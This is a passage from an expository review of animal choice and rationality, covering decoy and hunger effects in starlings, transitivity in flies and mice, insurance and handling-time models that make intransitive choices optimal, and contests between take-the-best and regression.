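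The slow decoy was a worse version of the large option, and the small decoy was a worse version of the quick one. If starlings responded to decoys as people do, each decoy should have increased the popularity of the option it resembled. But a bird trained with the slow decoy also got five times as much food from each decoy trial as a bird trained with the small one.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues first replaced the decoys with free food, giving ten starlings the amount that one decoy or the other would have provided. The birds preferred the large option in both conditions, but more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.008). So a difference in intake was enough to change the strength of their preference.

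Twelve other starlings, in two groups of six, then trained with the decoys. In one group, the experimenters let the decoys affect how much the birds ate. These birds tended to prefer the large option more when they had trained with the small decoy (p = 0.06), and the difference grew during a session (p = 0.006), as expected if hunger was building up. This is the opposite of the effect that decoys usually have on people.

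The same group also appeared to violate regularity and the constant-ratio rule, but only in a comparison across treatments. The birds chose the quick option more often with all three keys, including the slow decoy, than with only the two main keys after training with the small decoy (p = 0.049 for regularity, p = 0.039 for the constant-ratio rule). The researchers found no significant differences between two-key and three-key trials from the same treatment, in which hunger was equal.

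The experimenters gave the other six birds extra food so that they ate the same amount with either decoy. In these birds, the difference in preference was not significant (p = 0.68), and neither rule was significantly violated.

The experiment shows that hunger can make choices look inconsistent, and the direction of the effect makes this more convincing. It is weaker evidence that decoys have no effect of their own. With only six birds in a group, the experimenters could easily have missed a modest effect, and the crucial result in the uncontrolled group wasn't quite significant at the 5% level.

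Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply their explanation to two earlier studies, one of which is the hummingbird experiment. Birds that spent some visits on the decoy probably took in less energy, and a hungrier bird might care more about choosing the richer flower. That is possible, but the hummingbirds could drink from as many wells as they liked on each visit, so they could have made up for the lost energy.

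The other study gave two groups of gray jays different experience before the same test. The first group chose between one raisin and three, while the second chose between two options of one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin near the entrance of a tube and three deeper inside. The second group was more willing to go deep. Its birds had collected only about 25 raisins each before the test, compared with about 62 in the first group. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that these birds took more risk because they had less food stored.

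However, Nevai and colleagues (2007) report that gray jays given extra food became *more* willing to accept danger for a larger reward. They built a model in which this could be adaptive, but the hunger explanation of the earlier result requires the opposite effect. If extra food can make an animal either bolder or more cautious, researchers can attribute nearly any shift in its choices to hunger unless they measure hunger's effect separately, as the starling experiment did.

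Hunger doesn't easily explain the jays' intransitive choices either. The experimenter used all six possible orders of the three pairings equally often, so differences in how much food the birds had stored should have roughly averaged out. Hunger explains the worms' choices even less well, since the worms followed innate attractions without training and had gone without food for about the same time before each test. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim to explain every reported violation.

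Experimenters can also overlook time constraints. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, gave 12 capuchins a choice between a favorite food alone and the same food with a much less preferred item added. As a group, the monkeys preferred both. But eight of the 12 showed no clear preference when trials were ten seconds apart, compared with five when trials were 30 seconds apart. With less time between trials, eating the poor item may get in the way of enjoying the good one.

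### Animals that pass

Male fruit flies' choices of mates were almost perfectly transitive in experiments by Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), reported in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*. Males chose between females from two inbred lines at a time, covering every pairing of ten lines. Their preferences were transitive in 95% of the 120 possible trios of lines, compared with the 75% expected by chance. The result was 95% again when the experiment was repeated, and 99% with males of an unrelated strain.

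These results apply to groups of males, because each male chose only once and so couldn't have contradicted himself. They also partly reflect the females' behavior. Females from some lines accepted males more readily, and when the researchers corrected for this, the share of transitive trios fell to 88%. The popular females also tended to produce more offspring, but only when the researchers excluded one unpopular and very fertile line, and the correction for female behavior removed the link.

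In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017) tested individuals much more thoroughly. Fifteen mice lived in cages with four water dispensers, which they visited almost 600 times in a typical 18-hour session. The dispensers differed in how much water they gave in some sessions, from 6 to 22 µl, and in how often they gave water in others, from 20% to 80% of visits. The mice didn't violate transitivity, regularity or independence of irrelevant alternatives.

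In each of these tests, the options differed in only one way. Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, earlier studies had found violations only when options differed in two or more ways. Starlings also passed tests in which the options differed only in delay or only in the probability of food. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime molds, reports that slime molds consistently choose the better of two options that differ in a single attribute.

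Consistency is easy when the options differ only in the amount of one thing, because an animal that compares attributes one by one will then make the same choices as an animal with a single scale of value. The two may choose differently when they have to trade food against danger, or volume against sweetness, and most of the violations come from choices of this kind. The flies are an encouraging exception, since they chose consistently among females that differed in many ways at once.

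### Gambling when hungry

In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested the energy-budget rule on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The birds chose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. As the rule predicts, they mostly preferred the fixed number when their expected intake covered their needs, and the variable number when it didn't. In 1990 Caraco's group produced a similar switch by changing the temperature: juncos preferred the variable option when it was cold and the fixed one when it was warm.

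Later evidence was much less favorable to the energy-budget rule. Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of foraging under risk in 1996. When the amount of food varied, animals usually avoided the risk or were indifferent to it, and their preference depended on their energy budget in only some studies. When the delay before food varied, they always preferred the variable option. Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the evidence again in 2013 and found little support for the rule.

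The results on delay suggest a different explanation, that birds may value food in proportion to one divided by the wait. Suppose a bird can wait 10 seconds for food every time, or take an even chance of waiting 1 second or 19. The average wait is the same, but for such a bird the steady option is worth 0.1 and the gamble is worth the average of 1 and about 0.05, or about 0.53. It will choose the gamble whether it is starving or full. The starlings in *Rationality in risk-sensitive foraging choices by starlings* strongly preferred variable delays in all three experiments.

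A 2004 meta-analysis by Elke Weber, Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais found that the choices of birds and insects depended much more on how variable a reward was relative to its average than on its variance. This makes sense if animals perceive amounts proportionally, so that the difference between two seeds and four seems larger than the difference between 20 and 22.

The energy-budget rule hasn't held up as a general description of how animals deal with risk. It may still hold for a small bird close to starvation, the case it was derived for. Lim and colleagues argue that selection for the rule is weak in well-fed animals, which could explain many of its failures.

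Consistency tests on gambles also give mixed results. Bateson (2002) let starlings choose among food sources that gave a constant, a moderately variable or a highly variable number of pellets. Overall, the birds violated neither transitivity nor regularity. But they preferred their favorite to their second favorite more strongly when all three sources were available, so their relative preferences depended on which options they had.

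### What a consistent animal might be doing

Even perfectly consistent choices wouldn't show how an animal makes them. It might compare the options when it sees them, or it might respond to each one separately and take whichever it responds to first, and both methods can produce the same ranking. *Choosing fast and simply* used response times to tell these methods apart in starlings. If the birds stop to compare, choosing between two options should take longer than responding to one. If they respond to each option separately, choosing should be quicker, because they act on whichever response comes first. The starlings were quicker when they had a choice, which suggests that they weren't comparing the options.

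Starlings also remember how good an option was relative to others. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven birds chose between two options with the same ten-second delay, and 70% of the time they took the one that had ranked higher in the setting where they learned about it. But when two options had ranked equally in training, they chose a ten-second delay over a five-second one only 20% of the time. A test using options from only one setting could easily have missed the effect of rank.

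Testing whether an animal's choices are consistent also doesn't measure how well it chooses. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that maximizes its food intake can violate transitivity when its current options are a clue to what will be available next. An animal can also have a stable preference that reduces its food intake. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015), Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik gave starlings a choice between two options that produced food only some of the time. One was less likely to produce food, but after choosing it the birds saw a signal that showed whether food was coming. They preferred that option and so got less food, even though they couldn't use the information.

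The birds hadn't misjudged the odds. When Vasconcelos and colleagues let them choose between the signals themselves, at least 83% of the time they took the one that guaranteed food over one that meant a 50% chance of it, and they almost never took the one that meant no food. They ranked the signals by the probability of food, as a maximizer would, but they didn't rank the two original options that way.

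## Why successful animals can choose inconsistently

The starlings that gave up food for a useless signal were wild-caught adults, so they had all fed themselves before capture. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) discusses two reasons why animals that do well in nature can seem to choose badly in experiments. One is that the observer is wrong about which choice is best, often because the setting under study is too simple. The animal may then be a maximizer whose consistency the observer can't see. The other is that the animal follows a rule that works in its usual surroundings but not in new ones, in which case it isn't maximizing in the experiment.

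### An option kept in reserve

In another paper that year, the same three biologists modeled a forager that has to avoid both starvation and predators, and found that the choices that give it the best chance of surviving can be intransitive. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain why in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. A well-fed animal should feed where it is safe, and a starving one should go where it is most likely to find food. For an animal in between, the best choice depends on what it could do if it ran short of food later. A dangerous place with plenty of food can serve as insurance. Even if the animal doesn't go there now, being able to go there in an emergency lets it accept less food today.

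An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a cycle. A bird has to get through the last two days of winter. It starts well fed, so it can survive one day without food but not two. Each day it picks one feeding place, and the places open on the first day are also open on the second.

| Place | Chance of finding food | Chance that a predator kills the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 40% | 0% |
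| Verge | 60% | 9% |
| Field | 95% | 10% |

If the bird eats on the first day, it only has to avoid predators on the second, so it goes to the safest place available. If it doesn't eat, it must both find food and escape predators on the second day. Its chance of doing both is 40% in the hedge, about 55% on the verge and 85.5% in the field.

Suppose only the hedge and the verge are open. If the bird starts in the hedge, its chance of surviving both days is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.546, or about 73%. If it starts on the verge, the chance is 0.91 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.546), or about 74%, so it should start on the verge. The same calculation for the other combinations gives these chances of survival:

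| Places open | Hedge first | Verge first | Field first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge and verge | 72.8% | **74.5%** | – |
| Hedge and field | **91.3%** | – | 89.3% |
| Verge and field | – | 80.8% | **81.7%** |
| All three | **91.3%** | 85.7% | 89.3% |

On the first morning, the bird should choose the verge over the hedge, the hedge over the field, and the field over the verge. When the field is closed, the hedge is too risky because a bird that goes hungry there has only the verge to fall back on. When the verge is closed, the bird can risk a day without food in the hedge because the field is such a good fallback. When the hedge is closed, the bird faces predators at both remaining sites, and the extra food in the field is worth one more percentage point of danger.

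The last row also violates regularity. When the field is open, the bird chooses the hedge instead of the verge on the first morning, so the hedge's share of first-morning choices rises from zero to 100%, even though the bird doesn't visit the field that morning. Differences in hunger could explain the shift in the starling decoy study, but not this one, because the bird is equally well fed in every row.

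The example works only because the options persist. If the places open today didn't help predict which would be open tomorrow, the bird's prospects for tomorrow would be the same whichever pair it saw today. Each place would then have one fixed value, and no cycle could occur. Biologists call the tendency of conditions to resemble those nearby or in the recent past *autocorrelation*. A model by Waksberg and colleagues seemed to show that inconsistent choosers could outcompete consistent ones without autocorrelation, but Fawcett and colleagues point out that animals in that model couldn't adjust their choices to their energy reserves, so the best rule was not among those compared.

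### When a meal takes time

The insurance model depends on the animal's reserves going up and down. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston get similar results for an animal that only maximizes its rate of food intake. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, these results require that the options available now help predict those available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

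Suppose a forager searches for 10 seconds before each meal. Food A yields 10 units and takes 9 seconds to handle, while food B yields 4 units and takes 2 seconds. If it finds both foods on every search, the forager should take A, because it earns 10/19, or 0.53 units per second, by always taking A and only 4/12, or 0.33, by always taking B.

Now suppose a third food, C, turns up at half of all encounters, alongside the other two. C yields 20 units in 2 seconds, so the forager should always take it. When C is absent, the forager faces the same choice between A and B as before. Its overall rate is

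$$\frac{0.5\times 20 + 0.5\times 10}{10 + 0.5\times 2 + 0.5\times 9} = 0.97$$

if it takes A on those occasions, and

$$\frac{0.5\times 20 + 0.5\times 4}{10 + 0.5\times 2 + 0.5\times 2} = 1.00$$

if it takes B. So it should now take B.

A yields 6 more units than B but takes 7 more seconds, or about 0.86 units for each extra second. The extra time is worth spending if the forager otherwise averages 0.53 units per second, but not if it averages 1.00. C can change the choice between A and B even when it isn't available, because it might turn up after the next search. The University of Bristol compares this to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer's better choice between two houses can depend on a third, because some houses take longer to renovate than others.

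This forager's preferences depend on context, but they don't yet form a cycle. We can create one by replacing C with D, a large item that yields 15 units but takes 16 seconds to handle. Suppose there are three woods, each with a different pair of foods, and one wood where food is easier to find than in the others. The forager can tell which wood it is in from the pair in front of it.

| Foods in the wood | Search time | Rate from each food (units per second) | Best choice |
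|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 seconds | A 0.53, B 0.33 | A |
| B and D | 2 seconds | B 1.00, D 0.83 | B |
| A and D | 10 seconds | A 0.53, D 0.58 | D |

The forager chooses A over B, B over D, and D over A, yet in each wood it eats as fast as possible. Peter Trimmer told BioEd Online, in *why irrational choices can be rational*, that people who saw such behavior in the past had "simply assumed that it is not optimal". They supposed that the animal wasn't adapted to the task, or that working out the best choice was too demanding.

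The models show that cycles are compatible with maximizing, but they don't establish that the gray jays, worms or honeybees in the last section chose in cycles for these reasons. To explain a particular cycle this way, researchers would have to show that the options come and go as the model requires, at least where the animal normally lives.

### Consistent choices or a consistent policy?

A defender of maximization can reasonably reply that the animals are perfectly consistent and the observer has described their options too narrowly. "The hedge, with the field to fall back on" is a different option from "the hedge, with only the verge to fall back on", and the cycle disappears if we count them separately. In a related argument, Fawcett and colleagues say that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices. Such a choice can be between whole decision rules, each of which specifies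 what to do in every situation the animal might meet in its life. An animal's actual choices are part of a long sequence, and the axioms don't require each of them to look consistent by itself.

For the bird in winter, the reply is clearly right. Every plan has a probability of survival, and numbers can't form a cycle. As with the energy-budget rule, survival is the outcome that counts, and the bird maximizes expected utility in every row of the table. The forager in the woods also has a single scale of value once we fix how fast it can earn food elsewhere. If it can earn $R$ units per second, an item with $e$ units of energy and $h$ seconds of handling is worth

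$$V = e - Rh.$$

At a rate of 0.5, A is worth 5.5, B is worth 3 and D is worth 7. At a rate of 1, A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and D is worth −1. The ranking changes with $R$, but it is transitive at any one value of $R$.

The triviality objection, that an observer can make any animal's choices look consistent by redescribing its options, does not apply here, because the observer named the currency first and added to the description only things that affect it. The insurance explanation can therefore be tested. Suppose the experimenter opens only two places on the first day but lets the bird learn that all three will be open on the second. The fallback is then the same in every pairing, and the survival figures are those in the last row of the table. The bird should prefer the hedge to both the field and the verge, and the field to the verge. If it still chose in a cycle, the insurance explanation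 would be wrong.

A trader would also have trouble pumping money from this bird. The trader needs it to swap the hedge for the verge, the verge for the field, and the field for the hedge. But a bird that knows all three places are open to it has no reason to leave the hedge. Its preferences cycle only across situations in which different places are closed.

On this reply, an animal that maximizes has a coherent policy, but its individual choices needn't look coherent, so knowing what it maximizes may not be enough to predict them. Somebody who knew that the bird maximized its chance of survival, but not which places would be open tomorrow, couldn't predict where it would feed today or work out its choice between the hedge and the field from its other two choices. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum discussion of the 2014 model, distinguishes a behavior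 from the strategy it belongs to, and one participant observes that "animals of this species typically choose food A over food B" could loosely describe either. Consistency tests record the behavior, so an animal with an excellent strategy can fail them, and failing isn't good evidence that an animal maximizes nothing.

It also means that selection for success needn't remove inconsistency from single choices. D'Onofrio and colleagues conclude from their work on capuchins that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence". This fits both models if it refers to single choices, but the policies in the models are entirely coherent. An animal that made its single choices more consistent would do worse. For example, a bird that always preferred the hedge to the verge would be less likely to survive when only those two were open.

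### Is there one quantity?

The reply has been easy to make so far because each model was built around a single quantity for the animal to maximize. Over a real lifetime, that quantity would have to be fitness. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) reports that the idea that natural selection maximizes fitness "gets a bad press in population genetics". Elsewhere in biology, the view that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximize their fitness is still widespread. Biologists therefore disagree about the premise on which the reply depends.

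An animal also can't learn from its fitness, because its fitness isn't settled until after it dies. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, argue that animals must therefore rely on quicker signals, such as hunger. These signals can reflect how much a meal adds to survival or fertility, but in Price and Jones's model they don't capture how good and bad years combine. Effects on fitness multiply across years, so a single disastrous year can cancel any number of good ones.

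Herders in northern Kenya face a version of this problem. A herd of goats grows about three times as fast as a herd of camels, even allowing for drought, yet the herders keep both and shift toward camels as they get richer. Price and Jones report that a household with a mixed herd of mostly camels has nearly a 70% chance of lasting long term, compared with 0.4% for one that keeps only goats.

In this model, an agent can reach maximum fitness by weighting probabilities pessimistically, giving good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. Suppose that, for each outcome, it squares the probability of doing at least that well and calculates its weights from those squares. A gamble with a 20% chance of 12 units, a 70% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of nothing is then worth only 4.33 units to the agent, so it takes a certain 5 units instead.

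Both options include a 70% chance of 5 units. If that part is replaced with nothing in both, the agent must choose between a 30% chance of 5 units, which it values at 0.45, and a 20% chance of 12, which it values at 0.48. It now prefers the 20% chance of 12. This reversal violates the independence axiom, because the only change was to a part that both options share. An agent can therefore maximize the measure of fitness while violating one of the four axioms in the units it uses to decide.

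A defender can argue instead that the long-run growth of the agent's lineage is what counts. But then the maximizer may no longer be the individual. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* considers a population in which every individual chooses once between two actions, taking the first with some inherited probability. Suppose the actions are nesting in a valley and nesting on a hill. In three years out of four, only the valley nests produce young, and in the fourth year only the hill nests do. Each successful nest produces three young.

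An individual that wants the most surviving young on average should always choose the valley. But if all individuals of a type did so, the type would die out in the first bad year. If each chooses the valley with probability $f$, the type multiplies by $3f$ in valley years and by $3(1-f)$ in hill years, so its typical yearly growth is

$$3f^{0.75}(1-f)^{0.25}.$$

This is highest when $f$ is 0.75, at about 1.71. The type that takes over therefore chooses the hill a quarter of the time, even though choosing the hill cuts an individual's chance of having young from 75% to 25%. According to the model's paper, such behavior may be irrational from the individual's perspective but not necessarily from the population's. This kind of rationality is hard to use for predicting an individual, because the utility function is the population's.

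### Rules that fit the usual world

In Houston and colleagues' second explanation, selection acts on how well a rule performs. Several rules may perform about equally well in the environment where they evolved, so that selection favors none of them strongly. In a new environment, such as a laboratory, the same rules may no longer perform equally well, and some may perform very badly.

One illustration is the debate over the matching law, which says that an animal divides its choices among options in proportion to the rewards it has received from each. Dividing visits this way can earn close to the maximum when food sources refill while the animal is away, but it earns clearly less in some laboratory arrangements. An experimenter who saw only the first case couldn't tell whether the animal was matching or maximizing.

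The forager in the three woods shows how this could happen with a cycle. Imagine it in a cage where the pause between trials is always 10 seconds and it meets all three pairs equally often. If it keeps its habits from the woods, it takes A, B and D equally often and earns an average of 29 units every 57 seconds, or 0.51 per second. It would earn 0.56 if it took D over B, because B is the better choice only where the next meal is close. The cycle that was optimal in the woods now reduces its food intake by about 10%. Fawcett and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in real experiments on context-dependent choice. Animals may respond as though the current options predict the next ones, even though in these experiments they don't.

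The starlings tested by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the most striking case because they lost so much food. The informative option, whose light showed at once whether food was coming, gave food 20% of the time, and the other option gave it 50% of the time. With either option, the bird waited 10 seconds for the outcome. By the end of the first phase, six birds were choosing the informative option 99.9% of the time, so they got 60% less food than they could have.

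The experimenters then cut the informative option's chance of food to 15% and then to 10%. The birds hardly changed their choices, although by then they were giving up 80% of the available food. At 5% they still chose the informative option about three-quarters of the time on average, with more variation between birds. They switched only when it gave no food.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this with a foraging model. Let $s$ be the time a predator spends searching, $t$ the length of a chase, $h$ the time it takes to eat the prey, and $p$ the chance of a catch. If every chase runs its full length, the predator's rate of intake is

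$$\frac{p}{s+t+ph}.$$

This always favors the option with the higher $p$. But a wild predator that sees its prey escape can give up at once. If the early signal lets it abandon every hopeless chase, its rate becomes

$$\frac{p}{s+p(t+h)}.$$

If the animal also ignores search time, which is the same for both options, the value of the informative option simplifies to $1/(t+h)$, which doesn't depend on $p$. That would explain why the birds barely reacted as the odds got worse. With a 10-second wait and negligible eating time, the informative option seems to be worth 0.1 meals per second and the other only 0.05.

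The paper describes the birds' preferences as ones that would maximize gains if they could use the information, but this is true only if searching is very quick. With the original odds, the informative option is better under the second formula only when the search time $s$ is under about 3.3 seconds, and the pause between trials, which stands in for search time, was 25 seconds. Even if the birds could have skipped the wait after bad news, they would have gained only about half as much from the informative option as from the other.

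The explanation therefore requires birds to ignore both the wait after bad news and the time spent searching. Ignoring the wait does no harm in the wild, where a predator needn't wait after bad news. Ignoring search time could make a wild bird lose food whenever it had to choose between two prey at once. Like Stephens, the authors think wild foragers mostly meet prey one at a time, which would make such choices rare. They also found that the speed with which a bird accepted each option alone predicted which one it took when both appeared. This fits the earlier evidence that starlings respond to each option separately.

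Vasconcelos and colleagues still defend optimality models despite all this. They argue that natural selection does the optimizing, over generations, and the animal just carries out the result. They disagree with Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten, two leading advocates of studying heuristics, who wanted a theory of bounded rationality without optimization. Their defense of the method is reasonable, but to predict what the bird will do in a cage, you also need to know which shortcuts selection left in place.

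Fawcett and colleagues collect other habits that could come from rules suited to a changing world. Birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they discovered when hungry to one they discovered when well fed, sometimes even if the second is more profitable. In simulations, this habit evolves when conditions shift slowly between rich and poor, the best food differs between the two, and the animal can't tell directly which conditions it is in. Low reserves are then a sign of bad times, when a correct choice matters most, but they aren't such a sign in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides which animals go hungry.

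Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only ever had 20%. An animal that cared only about the current state of the world would ignore past food. But when an animal doesn't know how quickly conditions change, the food it used to get is evidence about what might become available again.

Some animals use different rules for different foods. Noisy miners, a kind of bird, search for insects using movement-based rules, since insects are hidden and mobile. They search for nectar using spatial memory, since flowers stay in place and take time to refill. This is a clear example of heuristics that are each specific to one domain, and the miners feed themselves well with them.

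An inconsistency may persist because it does the animal almost no harm, a possibility Fawcett and colleagues also mention. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey, Ada, whose choices among foods included several cycles when she was full. The monkeys chose more consistently when hungry, as we'd expect if they took more care when food mattered more.

### Changing the environment

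An experimenter can tell the two explanations apart by changing the environment, giving the animal time to learn, and seeing whether the goal or the rule persists.

An experimenter could test whether the caged forager maximizes its intake or follows a fixed rule. If it maximizes intake, it should start taking D over B once it has learned that the pause is always 10 seconds, and its cycle should disappear. If it follows the rule "take the quick item when B and D appear together", it will go on choosing in a cycle. For the bird in winter, the experimenter could remove all the food from the field but leave the field in plain view. A bird that maximizes survival should then move from the hedge to the verge, as it would if the field had closed. A bird whose rule is to feed in the hedge whenever it can see the field will stay in the hedge.

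The change must make pursuing the goal lead to different behavior from following the rule. Hiding the field from view as well would not help, because both birds would then move to the verge.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. For one group of six starlings, they moved the informative signal from the start of the 10-second wait to the end. The odds and the total wait stayed the same, so a bird trying to get the most food should have chosen the 50% option with either timing. The late-signal group chose it almost every time, but a control group with the original timing chose the 20% option 98% of the time. We'd expect this from a rule that ignores time spent waiting after bad news, because the late signal left no such time to ignore. If only the late-signal group had been tested, the birds would have looked like maximizers.

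A mistaken belief is a less likely explanation here than it was for the starlings that stayed longer after long trips. The birds in the first experiment had up to 420 trials a day for ten days before the experimenters changed anything, and they could never cut a wait short. For another group of five birds, the experimenters left out the signal that food was certain but kept the signal that no food was coming. These birds at first preferred the 50% option, which earned the most food, but moved to the 20% option as they gained experience over the following sessions.

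Still, the rule was somewhat sensitive to food, since the birds in the first experiment gave up the informative option once it stopped providing any. A test that changed the environment only once could therefore have made them look either rigid or sensible, depending on the size of the change.

Fawcett and colleagues suggest varying how often conditions change. For example, a laboratory environment could be either rich or poor each day. If the chance of switching is 10% a day, each spell lasts ten days on average, and today's conditions are a good guide to tomorrow's. If the chance is 50%, they are no guide at all. Experimenters could keep groups of animals under each pattern and then give them all the same choices. Animals that can learn the pattern should stop using present conditions to predict future ones when the chance is 50%. If they don't, their expectation that conditions will persist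 is probably built in.

They also propose comparing species, since biases like these should be stronger in animals that live on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazers. The existing evidence is patchy. Studies have found that honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals react to a drop or rise in quality in the way described above, but that goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens and pigeons don't. Differences in ecology or inherited differences in how their nervous systems work might explain this.

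Experimenters could also let fruit flies or nematodes evolve for many generations under a new pattern of change. If individual animals kept the old bias all their lives but their distant descendants lost it, that would support the view that selection optimized the rule and each animal only followed it.

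## Contests between simple heuristics and optimizing methods

The starlings that gave up food for a useless signal seem to have followed a rule outside the conditions it suited. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether rules of thumb are always worse than calculation for an agent with enough information and computing power. They applied simple rules and optimizing methods to the same questions and counted the right answers. The simple rules did much better than most experts expected.

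### Too much to calculate

Herbert Simon often argued that if chess is too hard to compute, everyday problems with vaguer rules are unlikely to be easier. Every chess position has a best move, but finding it by looking ahead to the end of the game would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chess programs have since overtaken every human player, but they use better approximations and don't work the game out to the end.

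Simon therefore wanted theories of decision-making to specify how an agent searches, when it stops and how it then chooses. In his own proposal, satisficing, the agent sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. For example, a house-hunter who wants two bedrooms within half an hour of work might buy the first house that qualifies, without estimating the value of houses she hasn't seen.

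He also thought that a simple rule can do well if it suits its surroundings, a fit that researchers call *ecological rationality*. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe how a baseball player can catch a ball that is already high in the air. The player fixes his gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This takes him to the right spot without estimating the ball's speed, its spin or the wind. The rule fails at the start of the ball's flight, when he needs a slightly different one.

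Leonard Savage, whose theorem is one of the foundations of expected-utility theory, put limits on the theory in 1954 by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of roulette, the agent can list every possible state and consequence and attach a probability to each. Savage compared his theory to the proverb "look before you leap", and thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to a whole life, because a person would have to choose among all life plans at once. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, similarly reserves "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody knows, or could know, all the future states and their consequences.

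Savage's point limits the reply that an animal with inconsistent choices may still have a coherent policy. Natural selection can approximate such a policy over many generations, but an individual in a large world can't work one out in advance.

### One good reason

The heuristic that researchers have tested most is *take-the-best*, which guesses which of two things scores higher on some measure. For example, which of two American cities has more homeless people per million inhabitants? Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, use data on 50 cities from the 1980s. They rank the available cues by *validity*, which is

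$$v = \frac{R}{R+W},$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong guesses the cue would produce in pairs of cities that differ on it. Rent control has the highest validity, 0.9. If only one of two cities has rent control, that city has the higher rate of homelessness nine times out of ten.

| Cue, in order of validity | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Rent control | No | No |
| Few vacant homes | Yes | No |
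| Warm climate | No | Yes |

To compare Chicago and New Orleans, take-the-best proceeds as follows:

1. Look up the most valid cue. Neither city has rent control, so go on to the next cue.
2. Chicago has few vacant homes and New Orleans doesn't, so stop searching.
3. Choose Chicago.

The rule stops before the third cue, which would have favored New Orleans, and correctly chooses Chicago. Chicago's rate was 6,618 per million, against 2,671 for New Orleans. When the rule compares Chicago with New York, it stops at rent control and wrongly chooses New York, whose rate was 5,024. If no cue distinguishes two cities, the rule guesses.

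Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, point out that take-the-best doesn't allow trade-offs, because no combination of less valid cues can outweigh a more valid one. They regard this as violating a version of the continuity axiom. But when the cues are yes-or-no, maximizing a score can give the same answers as the rule. For example, a city could get four points for rent control, two for few vacant homes and one for a warm climate. Chicago then gets two points and New Orleans one. Take-the-best always chooses the city with more points, because each cue is worth more than all the less valid ones combined.

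So someone who follows this rule chooses *as if* maximizing something, and their choices never form a cycle if all the facts are available. The contests therefore test whether an agent needs to weigh all its information to succeed, not whether successful agents are consistent.

### Twenty data sets

In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's original contest, the task was to pick the larger of two German cities. The contest covered all 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used nine cues, such as whether a city had a team in the top soccer league. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with varying amounts of knowledge. Take-the-best averaged 65.8% correct, the same as the best of its five rivals, and multiple regression averaged 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up less than a third of the available information.

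This was a draw, and the methods didn't have to learn from some cities and make predictions about others. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a harder test on 20 data sets, with between 11 and 395 objects and between three and 19 cues in each. The subjects included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and high-school dropout rates. Each method learned from half the objects and then compared pairs from the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

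| Method | How it decides | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Most valid cue that differs | 2.4 | 75% | **71%** |
| Tallying | Number of cues in favor | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | Weights that best fit the known data | 7.7 | **77%** | 68% |
| Minimalist | Random cue that differs | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the training data best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while take-the-best's fell by four. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists predicted that take-the-best would do five to ten points worse than regression.

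The Minimalist rule can produce circular answers because it picks cues at random. It might rank Bonn above Kiel on one cue, Kiel above Mainz on another, and Mainz above Bonn on a third. Yet in the German city contest it scored only about a point below the best methods. This result is weak evidence about how much harm intransitivity does, because the rule also ignores which cues are most valid, and that alone could explain the lost point.

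Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tested a stronger method than regression, a Bayesian network, on the same 20 problems. The network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, took days of computing time and beat take-the-best by up to three points on average. The format may also have favored simple rules. In the homelessness data, for instance, the researchers split five numerical cues at the median to make yes-or-no cues, which discarded information that regression could have used.

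In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) added stronger competitors to the German city contest, including a neural network and a method that builds decision trees. They concluded that take-the-best did well but not noticeably better than these competitors. It matched or beat them when they learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more.

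Henry Brighton noticed that, in that test, Chater and colleagues had scored each method on all the cities, including the ones it had learned from, which rewards memorization. When he scored the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat every rival, however many cities the methods had learned from. He found the same pattern in most of the 20 data sets. Most of the favorable results come from Gigerenzer's group, but scoring on new cases is standard in machine learning, and Brighton's correction seems right.

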